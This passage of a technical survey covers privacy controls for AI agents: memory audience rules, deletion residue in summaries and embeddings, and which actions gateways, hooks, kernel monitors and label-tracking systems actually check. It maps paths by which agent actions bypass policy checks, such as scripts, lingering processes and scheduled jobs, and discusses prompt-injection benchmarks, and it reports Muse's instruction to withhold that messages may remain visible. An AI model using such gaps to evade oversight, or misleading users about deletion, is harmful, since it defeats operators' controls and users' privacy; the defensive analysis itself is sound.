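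The list of current viewers comes from the messaging service, not from the model's output. If the list is missing or contradictory, the assistant assumes that anyone might be watching and uses only public information. The harness also sets a fact's audience when it records the fact. An attacker who plants text in a group chat can't make that text visible outside the group, though it may still mislead the group's members, including the owner.

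Liu tested the rule on 79 invented scenarios. The prompt included every permitted fact and no forbidden ones. In the 16 scenarios where the viewers were unclear, the assistant always fell back on public information. A comparison of two sets can't admit a forbidden fact if the sets are right, so these results mainly show that the software follows the rule in these cases. They provide little evidence about what happens when the messaging service misreports who is present.

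The review of the assistant's code is at least as useful. Liu checked every route from the assistant's three kinds of memory to the prompt. Recent messages are available only within the current turn. Searches of long-term notes include the permitted audiences in the query, so they filter notes before ranking them. The third kind is a graph that links people and things, and here the software fetches entries first and then drops the ones it can't approve. The function that looks up graph entries directly does this check itself, so a programmer who calls it can't forget to. MemClaw's lookup lacked that protection. The test scenarios did not put any facts in the graph, so the only evidence for that route is the code review.

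Summaries don't fit the rule, because one sentence about a person may draw on several conversations with different audiences. The graph's summaries don't record which facts they came from, so the assistant withholds them from everyone except the owner. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* concludes that a summary needs its own check against all the records behind it. A system that records where its information came from, as MNC does, could release a summary to anyone who was in every original audience.

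The rule is also stricter than people are. If the employee tells the manager and the colleague the same news in separate chats, the assistant can't mention it when all three are together, even though they all know it. Liu accepts this because the software would have to interpret the content to work out who already knows what, and it could make mistakes.

In other cases the rule is too lax, because it depends on who was present in the past, whereas the survey's version depends on who has permission now. A former project member who was present when the assistant learned a restricted detail would still pass Liu's test after leaving the project. The survey suggests testing a memory system by giving someone access, withdrawing it and restoring it, and checking whether the system applies each change.

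The rule also doesn't depend on why a fact was shared. If the employee had told the manager about the appointment to arrange sick leave, the rule would still let the assistant bring it up when the two discussed a promotion. In the terms of *PiSAs*, the rule enforces the label about who may see a fact but leaves the label about suitability to the model, and GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on suitability.

Like strict information-flow control, the rule would also stop the assistant from using its memory of the appointment in the harmless reply to the coordinator, unless someone declassified the busy hour.

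The workshop email shows a more serious gap. When the employee privately asks the assistant to draft an email to the colleague, only the employee can see that conversation, so the rule allows the appointment into the prompt. The assistant may then mention it in the draft. Liu excludes the safety of the assistant's actions from the rule's scope, so something else has to check the email before it is sent.

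## Does deleting or expiring a memory remove what was copied from it?

If a contract lets the coordinator keep the reply for a week, a system like MNC blocks reads of the note about Tuesdays once the week is over. But the note is still in storage, and the harness may have copied its contents to several other places during the week. To enforce the time limit fully, the system has to deal with those copies too.

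### Where the copies are

The coordinator's memory software might merge its notes overnight into a summary of the team that says the employee is away on Tuesday mornings. The software also computes the note's embedding to make it searchable. A cache, which keeps recent results so that the harness needn't fetch them again, may hold a search result that includes the note. The log contains the request that wrote the note, word for word.

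| Copy | What it holds | If someone deletes only the note |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The fact in other words, mixed with other facts | It stays, and a search can return it |
| Embedding | Numbers computed from the note's text | It stays unless the software removes or recomputes it |
| Cache | A recent prompt or search result | It stays until the cache expires or someone clears it |
| Log | The original wording, with a name and date | It stays until the log's own deletion date |

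Summaries have attracted the most attention. In October 2026, newspapers reported that Google had warned of "ghost" data in agents. The stories were based on Google Research's *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*, a workshop report that sets out research directions. The Korea Daily's *Agent AI Security* (2026) retells the report's example, in which an agent reads a personal email and saves a summary for future work. The user later deletes the email, but its salary or family details remain in the agent's memory. The example is an illustration and doesn't show how often agents later reveal such details.

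### Four meanings of "forget"

An agent's "forget" function could do any of four things:

- Hide the record, as MNC does after a deadline. Any route that lacks the check can still reach it.
- Instruct the model not to use the record, which remains in the prompt.
- Delete the record but leave its copies.
- Delete the record and everything derived from it.

Deleting a fact from memory prevents leaks much better than instructing the model not to reveal it. In *MEMLEAK*, Wang and Zhang (2026) invented 113 people with 20 facts each, told several memory systems to forget half of the facts, and then asked 1,053 questions about them. One system deleted nothing and relied on the model to withhold the forgotten facts, which it revealed in 17.0% of cases. The four systems that deleted the text revealed them in 0.3% to 0.9% of cases. One of the four also removed everything linked to the fact, but did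 no better than one that deleted only the text entry. The profiles contained only text, so there was little else to find.

It can be hard to tell which operation a commercial product performs. Harry Booth examined the internal instructions of Meta's agent, Muse, for TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026). A Meta spokesperson told TIME that users stay in control of their Muse and can always tell it to "forget" specific things it has learned. But forgetting a fact does not necessarily erase the message where the user shared it, and the instructions appear to forbid Muse from pointing this out. They read in part: "Do not tell the user that their original messages may remain visible".

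Someone who asks Muse to forget a diagnosis could reasonably believe that the message has gone too, though they may still see it by scrolling up. Meta did not dispute TIME's findings about the detailed files Muse keeps on its users, but TIME quotes no reply about this particular instruction.

A forgotten fact could also return to memory if the message containing it survives. Muse updates its files on users and their contacts every hour and analyses the day's conversations every night. If either process reread the old message, it could save the fact again. TIME's report doesn't establish whether this happens.

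### What survives in a summary

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted random codes such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829 in long chat histories and then tried to get an agent to reveal them. They varied three design settings: what the memory stored (the user's own words, key personal facts or one-sentence summaries), how many stored pieces a search put into the prompt, and how the system deleted information.

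Before any deletion, summaries leaked less than raw text. With Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, the questions extracted 73% of the codes from raw text but only 29% from key facts, while the agent's accuracy on questions that needed its memory fell from 57% to 52%. Retrieving fewer pieces also reduced extraction, but it lowered accuracy more. With raw text, going from six pieces to one reduced extraction from about 90% to 47% and accuracy from 66% to 46%.

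The researchers then deleted the codes and asked again. Their Forgetting Residue Score is

FRS_t = E[ AER_t(M′, c) ]

M′ is the memory after deletion, c is a planted code, and t is the tier of memory, either raw text or summaries. AER_t is the extraction rate from that tier, and E means the average over the codes. A score of 0.21 means questions could still extract 21% of the deleted codes. The table gives the score with Gemma 3 12B for whichever tier leaked more.

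| What the system did | Memory of raw text | Memory of key facts |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted nothing | 79% | 21% |
| Removed the code from the raw text only | 0% | 21% |
| Removed it from the raw text and rewrote the affected summaries | 0% | 0% |
| Removed it from every tier | 0% | 0% |
| Replaced it with a redaction mark in every tier | 0% | 0% |

Once the memory consisted of key facts, deleting the raw text had no measurable effect. The result for GPT-4o-mini was almost the same, at 22%. All three methods that changed the summaries worked, so the choice among them mattered little.

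The 21% probably understates the problem for real facts, because a summariser that picks out key personal facts is more likely to keep a regular doctor's appointment than a meaningless code. Deletion was also unusually easy in this test, because the software had the exact code to remove. An employee who asks an agent to forget "my appointment" doesn't supply the exact text to delete, and the summary may say "away on Tuesday mornings" instead. Chen and colleagues ran the deletion test on only 50 chat histories and did not examine caches or embeddings. Leftover embeddings may also be unsafe, since Wang and Zhang cite research on attacks that reconstruct text from them.

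A summary that copies everything leaks far more. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) joined all of an agent's records word for word into a summary, then deleted the record containing a secret code. A comparison agent went through the same steps without ever receiving the code. Asked a single direct question, Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, gave the deleted code in about two thirds of cases, while the comparison agent never did. Deletion doesn't explain the remaining third, because the code was still in the prompt. Either the model failed to use it or the scoring missed it in the answer.

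The scoring missed some leaks because the original instructions asked the model to put its answer in one field, but the scoring program read another. A reply containing the secret could therefore count as a failure to recover it. A developer whose deletion test finds no leaks should read some of the raw replies before trusting the result.

Searching the memory for the deleted text isn't a reliable test either. In another experiment, Saleh and colleagues left no complete copy of the code, only its three parts in separate records and a public rule for combining them. Three models reconstructed between 62% and 99% of the codes. The employee's appointment could survive the same way, with the hour in one note and the clinic's address in another.

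### Facts that other data gives away

Some agents also store images. Wang and Zhang describe a user who stored a preference for diving in warm tropical waters and then asked the agent to forget it. The system deleted the text and every image attached to that fact. Seven images attached to other facts remained, including pictures of a dive watch, a coral reef and a tropical coastline, and a model that can read images inferred the preference from them.

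To see how common this is, they tested 300 deleted facts about 38 of their invented people, using generated images. Each row of the table shows what the model still had when asked about a deleted fact.

| What the model had | Deleted facts recovered |
|---|---|
| The fact's own image | 48.7% |
| Only images attached to the person's other facts | 12.0% |
| The same, after software removed related images | 2.0% |
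| Only the text of the person's other facts | 18.3% |
| Images from unrelated profiles | 0.3% |
| Nothing | 0% |

Three language models from different companies judged whether each answer gave the deleted fact away. They were given the fact, the question and the answer, but not the images, and an answer counted as a leak if at least two of the three judged it to be one. Two people also judged a sample of 100 answers. They agreed with each other on 94%, and the models' verdict matched theirs on 92% on average. The models matched the people least often on the fact's own images, where people classed as leaks some answers that the models had not, so the 48.7% is probably too low.

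The 12.0% figure is fairly robust. It was 9.3% when a different model read the images and 10.6% with real stock photographs, and both differences are within the margin of error. However, stock photographs differ from a person's own camera roll, in which the same clinic car park might appear every Tuesday.

The larger figure for text doesn't contradict the earlier finding that deleted text almost never leaked, because the two experiments tested different things. In the earlier one, the researchers questioned the memory systems about what had been deleted, while here they gave the model the person's remaining facts and asked it to infer the missing one. Checking the text wouldn't catch every image leak, because 17 of the 36 facts recovered from images could not be recovered from the text.

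Whether these inferences are failures of deletion is debatable. Wang and Zhang count them as failures because the evidence comes from the same user's retained data rather than general knowledge. But a user who deletes a sentence about diving and keeps the photographs may not want the agent to ignore the reef in them. Their standard makes more sense for the appointment, since an employee who asks the coordinator to forget the appointment presumably doesn't want it to infer the clinic from a taxi receipt.

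Meeting this standard also means losing many of the remaining images. A model looked through them and removed any that seemed related to the deleted fact, which came to 21% of them. This cut the leak rate from 12.0% to 2.0% and eliminated 35 of the 36 original leaks. Five of the six facts that leaked afterwards had not leaked before, which Wang and Zhang attribute to fewer distracting images or inconsistent judging. Nobody has tested an equivalent clean-up for the text.

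### Keeping records of what came from what

Removing every copy is much easier if the system has provenance records, which list the sources of each stored item. When the coordinator deletes its note, the software can find the summary that used the note, delete that summary, and build a new one from the remaining notes. Saleh and colleagues tried this procedure, and recovery fell to zero. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) applies the same idea to conversations with a language model. Its method tracks which later messages depended on a deleted one, so that it can also delete rephrased versions and copies used in other sessions.

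Wang and Zhang offer a simple measure of how complete a deletion is:

FC = copies deleted / copies that exist

If the coordinator's note also exists as a summary, an embedding, a cached result and a log entry, deleting the note and its embedding removes two of the five copies, for a score of 2/5. The measure treats all copies alike, although a readable log entry is worse to leave behind than an embedding. It also requires a list of the copies, which most systems don't keep.

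The records have to be complete, as they were in the experiment by Saleh and colleagues, where their own software built every summary by a fixed rule. In ordinary use, the coordinator might read the note and then write a plan for next month in which every meeting starts at 11. The plan depends on the note, but a record of copied text wouldn't show that. Recording everything in the prompt as a source would link the plan to the note, but it would also link nearly everything else the coordinator wrote that day. One deletion could then force the system to rebuild most of its memory.

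Rebuilding takes computation and needs the original notes. A company that deletes raw conversations after summarising them, perhaps for privacy, can't produce a clean summary later and has to delete or redact the old one. Keeping the records may be less of a burden. Wang and Zhang cite a 2% loss of usefulness for Fides, which passes labels along in a similar way, and they consider the tracking an engineering job for which the parts already exist.

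Provenance records don't help with the photographs. The picture of the reef wasn't derived from the sentence about diving, so no record connects them. The 12.0% is what remained after the system deleted everything with a recorded link to the fact.

The system also has to stop a deleted fact from being saved again. Saleh and colleagues tested a filter that keeps a scrambled fingerprint of the deleted text, made with a secret key, and rejects any new note that matches it. The filter blocked exact copies but can't recognise a paraphrase, so "busy Tuesdays at ten" would get past a fingerprint of "not available Tuesdays at 10". The fingerprint also retains some information about the deleted text. It conceals a random code well, but a working week has only a few dozen hourly slots, so anyone who obtained the key and knew the form of the note could try every slot until one matched.

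## Which of an agent's actions does a policy check see?

Scopes, audience rules and deletion filters protect information only when the software applies them. MemClaw had rules about which group could read a record, but its lookup code didn't apply them. Agents make such gaps more likely because they can write and run new programs as they work.

Suppose the coordinator's harness checks every tool call against a policy that forbids sending the employee's reply to the manager's agent. If the model calls the email tool, the check can read the recipient and the text and refuse the call. But the model might instead write a script that sends a batch of updates, including the reply, and run it from its shell, the tool for running commands. The check then sees only a command to run a file, and the script sends the reply without another tool call. The model needn't have any bad intent, since a script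 is a sensible way to send twenty updates.

Anderson's definition of a reference monitor requires a check on every access, so a true monitor would have to catch the script's message too. A check on tool calls is a reference monitor only for actions that can't take effect any other way. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing company agents, states this as a condition on each operation o:

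o ∈ O_med

O_med is the set of operations that pass through an enforcement point. The system makes no decision about any other operation, so even a deny-by-default rule has no effect on it. Under this design, operators therefore classify every path by which an agent can act, for instance as mediated or explicitly blocked. A check's path coverage is the share of those paths that cross it.

Developers can easily overestimate the share of an agent's actions that a policy check sees. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system that checks agents' tool calls in its kernel, originally claimed complete mediation (a check on every path) across 123 paths. A later count found only 59 paths, of which 43 had checks, and the author withdrew the claim.

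### Where a check can stand

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Programs called tool servers provide the tools, and they may run on the same machine as the harness or on another one. For example, a tool server might give an agent access to a company calendar.

A gateway is a separate program between the harness and the tool servers. It can read each request in full, but an agent that contacts a server directly bypasses it. *Mandato* (2026) prevents this by having the servers accept connections only from the gateway, which proves its identity cryptographically. Muruaga also puts a single gateway in front of every tool, so the model can't bypass it by wording a request differently. Either arrangement would protect the calendar well, but a script could still post the employee's reply to an unrelated website unless something else blocked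 the connection.

The harness can also check a tool call itself, just before carrying it out. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets developers attach their own programs, called hooks, at this point. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook can read the tool's name and input and block the call. By default, though, a hook that crashes, times out or can't start usually doesn't block the call. A mistyped file name can therefore disable a policy, and the only sign is an error notice in the session's transcript. Developers can change this default and should do so for privacy rules.

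A policy engine inside the harness process is similar, but applies written rules to the values in each call. Fides works this way.

The last position is the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs have to go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network, so a check there can apply to the script as well as to the email tool. Claude Code's optional sandbox uses the operating system to restrict shell commands and any processes they start, but Anthropic notes that the agent's file tools, local tool servers and hooks run outside it. A developer who wants one boundary around everything has to run all of Claude Code inside a container, virtual machine or similar enclosure, which Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends for unattended work.

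### Fifteen paths and eight designs

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) listed 15 paths an agent's decision can take to its effect and worked out which controls would check each one. They arrived at the list through discussion with two AI models, which proposed their own lists and reviewed the others. The number 15 has no special meaning, since another group might well divide the paths differently.

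They compared eight designs:

- no control
- a gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP, the web's standard protocol
- the same gateway, with direct network connections blocked
- that arrangement, with local tool servers also behind the gateway
- the harness's own permission step
- the permission step plus a gateway for HTTP tool servers
- a policy engine inside the harness process
- a control in the kernel

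A design checks a path if actions on that path cross an enforcement point. It prevents a path if something other than the policy, such as a firewall, blocks the path. Otherwise, actions on the path bypass the design. The table shows four of the eight designs, with "depends" where the result varies with how the operator connects the parts.

| Path | Plain HTTP gateway | Gateway for all tool servers, direct connections blocked | Harness permissions | Kernel |
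|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that works only in the harness's memory | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Bypassed |
| File or network operation by the harness itself | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Command or script the harness starts | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked |
| Process that outlives the tool call | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Direct network connection | Bypassed | Prevented | Bypassed | Checked |
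| Connection through a local helper program | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Call to an HTTP tool server | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Call to a local tool server through pipes | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Call to a local tool server by another local channel | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
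| Delegation to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| Job handed to a scheduler | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Depends |
| Effect produced from the model's output without a tool call | Bypassed | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| Protocol request other than a tool call | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |

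Without any conditions, the plain gateway checks one path, harness permissions check five and the kernel position checks 13. Adding an HTTP gateway to the permissions, or using a policy engine instead, gives the same results as the permissions alone.

These counts are of paths, so they don't measure what share of an agent's actions is checked. If an agent did all its work through HTTP tool servers, the plain gateway would check everything it did. A path can also count as checked when the check reveals little about the action. Harness permissions count as checking a script because they inspect the command that starts it, but in the coordinator's case that command wouldn't show that the script sends the employee's reply to the manager.

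Five paths bypass every design that doesn't work at the kernel level: the harness's own operations, local helper programs, processes that outlive the call, scheduled jobs, and requests from a tool server. Combining gateways, permissions and policy engines would not catch them either. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining such designs gives a policy more detail to work with but no extra coverage. This is true of the five paths, and of the combination they tested, because harness permissions already cover everything a plain gateway reliably checks. But it is too strong as a general rule, because blocking direct connections closes a path that harness permissions miss, so using both would increase coverage.

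At least two of the five paths are also easier to control than the table suggests. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's tools for reading, writing and editing files as examples of the harness's own operations. According to Anthropic's documentation, these tools follow permission rules, so the harness can refuse a write before it happens. Another path is a tool server's requests back to the harness. Claude Code has a hook that can decline one kind of these, requests for input from the user. The table describes a generic harness, so developers should check how their own behaves.

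### What the test runs confirmed

To see whether controls behave as predicted, guardscope replays 15 fixed actions through a real harness. No language model takes part, so every run is the same. Seven actions are tool calls, and the other eight write files, start processes, open direct network connections or access credentials. A separate sensor records what happens in the kernel, and guardscope compares this record with the control's log. Before each run, the control has to refuse a test action, because a control that hadn't started properly would look like one with poor coverage.

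The runs matched the predictions for the actions they included. The plain gateway, from Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents, recorded decisions only for HTTP tool calls. Blocking direct connections stopped two more actions. Harness permissions checked both kinds of tool call but none of the other eight actions. Toyoda and colleagues apparently count the new processes among those eight as operations by the harness itself because no tool call started them, which would explain the apparent conflict with the table.

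For the kernel, they used ActPlane, the only kernel-level control they had identified for enforcing agent policies. It missed eight of the 15 actions: all seven tool calls and a network message sent by a method it doesn't monitor. ActPlane checked the other seven and stopped one, the launch of a new process. A kernel control covers a path only if its developers have attached a check to the relevant operation, so 13 paths is the most one could cover from this position, and a given product may cover fewer. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the three Linux kernels they tried.

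Harness permissions and ActPlane missed mostly different actions. Together they would have checked 14 of the 15, but none of the eight designs combines them. Toyoda and colleagues recommend pairing controls at different layers, which is probably the study's most useful practical result.

The 15 actions cover only four of the 15 paths: the harness's own operations, direct network connections, and tool calls over HTTP and through pipes. The rest of the table, including every "depends", is based on reasoning. The study measured only whether a control examined an action, so a policy that allows everything would score as well as a good one.

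### What the kernel can't read

Policy checks that cover more of an agent's actions get less detail about each one. When an agent reads a file through a tool server, a gateway receives a request to read a file, with the file's path. The harness also has access to the turn of the conversation that led to the request. A kernel control detects that one process, started by another, opened a file at that path, but this event is mixed in with events from programs unrelated to the agent.

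If the coordinator emails the manager's agent, the kernel sees a connection to a mail server but doesn't see whether the email contains the employee's reply. A kernel control could therefore enforce only part of the reply's scope. It could compare a network address with the permitted sinks, or block writes to the folder where the coordinator keeps its notes, but it couldn't check which fields a message contains or what purpose it serves.

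A kernel control can catch indirect violations that checks on tool calls miss. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested their kernel control on 38 rules from real coding projects, such as running the tests before committing a change. For each rule, an agent wrote two sequences of actions that obeyed it and three that broke it. One of the three broke the rule directly through a tool call, one through a script, and one through a file that looked harmless. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the 114 violations, while three checks on tool calls, including Fides, detected 34% to 40%. All the systems performed about equally well on direct violations, but the tool-call checks caught almost none of the violations in harmless-looking files.

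This is consistent with the poor result in guardscope, because these rules concern effects such as running a program, which ActPlane monitors. But Zheng and colleagues tested only rules that a kernel can enforce. They left out rules about file contents, although such rules made up 38% of the policies they found in 64 projects. A rule that lets the coordinator learn only whether an hour is free is also about content. The 77.2% is therefore good evidence for using the kernel to stop forbidden commands, but we can learn little from it about protecting particular facts.

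A refusal from the kernel also gives the agent little information. When ActPlane returned only a generic error, the agent then complied in 31.4% of the cases ActPlane detected. Compliance rose to 97.7% when ActPlane returned the rule that applied and what to do instead.

### Memory and forwarding on the same map

Toyoda and colleagues don't list storing, forwarding and retrieving information as separate paths. The table below is an inference from their definitions, not one of their results.

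| What happens | Nearest path | Gateway for all tool servers | Harness permissions | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinator saves a note through a memory server | Tool-server call | Sees the note | See the note | Sees traffic at most |
| It saves the note with the harness's file tool | Operation by the harness itself | Misses it | See it if the harness checks its file tools | Sees the file's name |
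| A nightly job merges old notes | Scheduled job or lingering process | Misses it | Miss it | Sees file names if its checks cover the job |
| The assistant passes the medical reason to a sub-agent | Delegation | Depends | Depends | May miss it |
| An agent reads a shared document as an MCP resource | Protocol request other than a tool call | Depends | Miss it | Sees traffic at most |
| The harness inserts stored notes into a new prompt | None | Misses it | Miss it | Sees a file open at most |

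An agent can save a note by one of several paths, depending on how the developer built the memory. A company has to find out where the notes go before it can know whether its gateway covers memory.

Guardscope's kernel result for delegation seems to overstate what the kernel can see. If both agents run in one process, the assistant's message goes from one prompt to the other without leaving the harness's memory. The only sign outside the process may be another encrypted request to the company that runs the model. Below the kernel, the result depends on whether the sub-agent goes through the same checks. In Claude Code it does, because the hooks that run before tool calls also run for a sub-agent's calls. But the hook that runs when a sub-agent starts can't stop it, so any check on the assistant's message to the sub-agent has to run earlier.

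MCP resources create a less obvious gap. These are documents that a tool server offers for the harness to read. A request to read one uses the same connection as a tool call but is not a tool call. If the coordinator's notes were offered as a resource, a gateway that examined only tool calls would pass them along unchecked.

Automatic insertion doesn't fit any of the 15 paths, because they all start after the model has produced something or a tool is already at work, and the harness inserts memory before the model has done anything. Anthropic describes both kinds of retrieval in Claude Code. The harness loads the start of the agent's index of notes, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, into every conversation. The agent opens the longer notes with its ordinary file tools when it needs them. A hook can block the agent from opening a longer note, but the hook that runs at the start of a session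 can't block anything. A line in the index about Tuesday appointments would therefore reach the prompt unless the code that builds the prompt applied something like Liu's audience rule.

### Holding an action until the evidence is in

Another approach is to put one monitor around the whole agent instead of trying to recognise each kind of action. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) run the model's harness, its tools and everything they start inside a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. Only three channels lead out: the files in the user's working directory, the network, and the terminal through which the user gives instructions and reads answers. The monitor, Kairos, watches these channels from outside the virtual machine. The coordinator's email tool and its script would both have to use the network, so the monitor would see the same kind of event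 from each.

Kairos can also read more than an ordinary kernel control because it decrypts outgoing web traffic. It would see the words "not 10, but 11" in a request to the manager's agent. But it doesn't get the name of the tool or the role of each value, so a policy has to refer to destinations and contents.

For each effect that would be visible outside, such as a file change or a network request, Kairos makes one of three decisions:

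- **Refuse** it if an explicit rule forbids it.
- **Release** it if the values that steer it, such as the recipient, come from a trusted source, and the destination is cleared for the data.
- **Defer** it in every other case.

The clearance condition is

ℓ(e) ⊑ clr(obj(e))

Here, ℓ(e) is the highest sensitivity level of any data in the effect e, and clr(obj(e)) is the level that its destination may receive. Kairos traces where data came from by matching input and output text, so it can miss a fact that the agent has reworded.

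Deferring helps because a single action often looks harmless until later ones reveal its purpose. In an example from Hempel and colleagues, an agent follows a web guide to set up a project. One step installs a small program that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code, which many projects do for good reasons. Kairos writes the program to a temporary copy of the files that only the agent can see, and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves a version, the program tries to send the user's private key to an attacker. The policy blocks that request, and Kairos then discards the program too. A monitor that had to decide at installation would have had to either block a common setup step or allow a dangerous program.

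Network requests are harder to postpone. Kairos can hold a request that changes something elsewhere and give the agent a stand-in reply, but an agent fetching a page needs the real answer, so Kairos has to decide before sending the request. A second language model or a person decides about deferred effects. Neither can override an explicit refusal, which limits the damage if an attacker misleads them.

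Hempel and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in emails and documents to take over an agent. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. Without an attack, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks, about the same as without Kairos. Refusing everything that Kairos would have deferred was about as secure, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks. Deferral worked less well on a benchmark of open-ended tasks, where later steps often needed the result of an action that Kairos had deferred. Under attack, the agent completed 37.1% of those tasks, compared with 55.5% with no defence.

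These results support the way Kairos makes decisions but don't test its coverage. The benchmarks only simulate their tools, so the researchers used an adapter that turned each simulated tool call into an event for the monitor, and no script had a chance to bypass the monitor. The adapter also supplied information about the tools that the real boundary would not have. Hempel and colleagues did time the real channels, which added about 2 milliseconds per file operation and 1 per network request. The attacks were planted instructions, so the results don't show how well Kairos would handle an agent that shares too much without being attacked.

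The boundary also leaves some of the coordinator's secondary uses unchecked. Kairos treats everything inside the virtual machine as part of the agent, so one agent there could pass the reply to another without it going through the monitor. Kairos mediates notes only if they are in the working directory. Claude Code normally keeps its own notes in the user's home folder, which would probably fall outside the mediated files if the whole harness ran inside the virtual machine. Hempel and colleagues define mediated state as whatever outlives a session, so it should include lasting memory, but an operator would have to set that up.

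Kairos logs traffic to the company that runs the model but always lets it through, because the agent can't work without it. Any notes the harness inserts into a prompt therefore leave the machine unchecked. Kairos also doesn't hold the agent's replies to its user, because Hempel and colleagues don't cover harm caused by the text of an answer. If the colleague who is planning a workshop asks the coordinator the question through the terminal, the answer can include the note about Tuesdays, and Kairos will not stop it.

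## What must a check remember to stop a leak spread over several steps or sessions?

A check that covers every action an agent takes can still miss a leak if it evaluates each action separately. Suppose the employee's assistant goes through the calendar on Monday evening and posts an update to the team channel the next morning, leaking information over four steps.

| Step | A rule that looks at one call | A label carried from the calendar |
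|---|---|---|
| Monday: the assistant reads the calendar | Allows it, because this is the assistant's job | Limits everything in this session to the employee and the assistant |
| Monday: it writes the note "specialist, Tuesday 10 to 11" | Allows it, because the notes are private | Gives the note the same limit |
| Tuesday: it reads the note in a new session | Allows it, because the note is its own | Limits the new session in the same way |
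| Tuesday: it posts "back at 11, after the specialist" | Allows it, because the assistant may post there | Blocks it, because the team may not read calendar data |

A filter on the final message might catch the word "specialist", but it would probably miss "back at 11, wish me luck with the results". The label works regardless of wording and needs only two rules. When the agent reads something, its session adds that item's label to those it already has. When the agent writes a memory, the memory takes the session's current labels. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents' memory, uses these rules to track untrusted data, and they work equally well for private data.

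Labels also have to persist between sessions. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a test case in which an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast and retrieves it three days later for an operations report. The tracking software saves its record of labels after the first session and loads it before the second. Without that step, the software would treat the retrieved forecast as an ordinary note.

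### What a monitor can guarantee by watching one run

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) cites Fred Schneider's result from 2000 that a monitor watching a single run of a program can enforce safety properties, which a run breaks at a definite moment and can't repair afterwards. "Never post calendar data to the team channel" is a safety property, and the monitor enforces it by stopping the post. "Eventually delete the note" is not, because a run that hasn't deleted the note yet could still do so later.

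The strongest form of secrecy isn't a safety property either. Non-interference requires that secrets have no effect on what outsiders see:

d₁ =ₚ d₂ ⇒ out(d₁) = out(d₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ are two possible sets of starting data, =ₚ means that their public parts are the same, and out is everything outsiders can observe. Suppose the assistant posts "good morning" every day except when the employee has a medical appointment. If it posts nothing one Tuesday, that looks harmless on its own. Finding the leak requires comparing that run with one where the calendar is empty on the same Tuesday, but a monitor observes only the run that happened.

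Monitors therefore check whether outgoing data might derive from a secret, and treat it as if it does unless they can rule that out. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* calls the resulting guarantee for Fides explicit secrecy. It covers the data an agent sends, but an outsider may still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Full non-interference would in practice forbid almost any public action after the agent had read a secret, and the paper rejects it as too restrictive. Label tracking can therefore block harmless messages and still miss what an outsider learns when the agent sends nothing.

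### One label for everything the model has read

Fides keeps a single label for the model's whole context. Each time a tool returns data, Fides combines that data's label with the context's label, and every tool call the model then writes inherits the combined label. This is crude, but nobody can reliably tell which part of a prompt influenced a model's output.

Once the assistant has read the calendar, this rule would stop it from posting anything to the team, even a message that the printer works again. To avoid this, Fides hides data that would make the context's label stricter. It stores the calendar entry in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still pass that name to a tool, for instance to email the entry to the employee. Fides then replaces the name with the content and checks the content's own label before the call runs.

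Sometimes the model has to know something about the hidden data. It can then question a second model that has no tools and, if the developer wishes, must answer in a fixed form. Fides ranks the forms by how much information they can carry:

yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

The label on an answer records what form the answer takes and how secret it is, so a policy can let a yes or no out and block free text. If the coordinator asks whether Tuesday at 10 is free, the second model can answer "no", which gives the coordinator one bit about the calendar and can't include the word "specialist".

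The researchers tested Fides on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the model. With policy checks on, none of the planted attacks succeeded. The table shows how many ordinary tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

| | Office tasks | Slack tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with one context label and checks | 37.0% | 20.0% |
| Fides with hidden variables and checks | 59.0% | 47.6% |

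Hiding data recovers much of the performance lost to the single label, but the remaining loss is far above the 2% that Wang and Zhang cite for Fides. A better model helps. With OpenAI's o1, Fides completed 16% more tasks on average than the ordinary agent under the same checks. The tests hid data only because it was untrusted, not because it was private, so they don't show how well an agent works with a hidden calendar.

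In Fides's formal model, data that a tool writes to storage also gets a label, so Monday's note could keep its label if the memory store had a place for it. *MemLineage* (2026) provides that place by attaching the label to the memory entry, and suggests running Fides on top. It also notes that an attacker who can write to the store could relabel entries unless cryptography protects the labels.

### Permitted readers on each value

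CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, labels individual values instead of the whole context. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes how it works. One model turns the user's request into a short program before it has seen any outside data. A second model reads emails, documents and other untrusted text when the program calls for it, but can't change the program. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy that checks those records.

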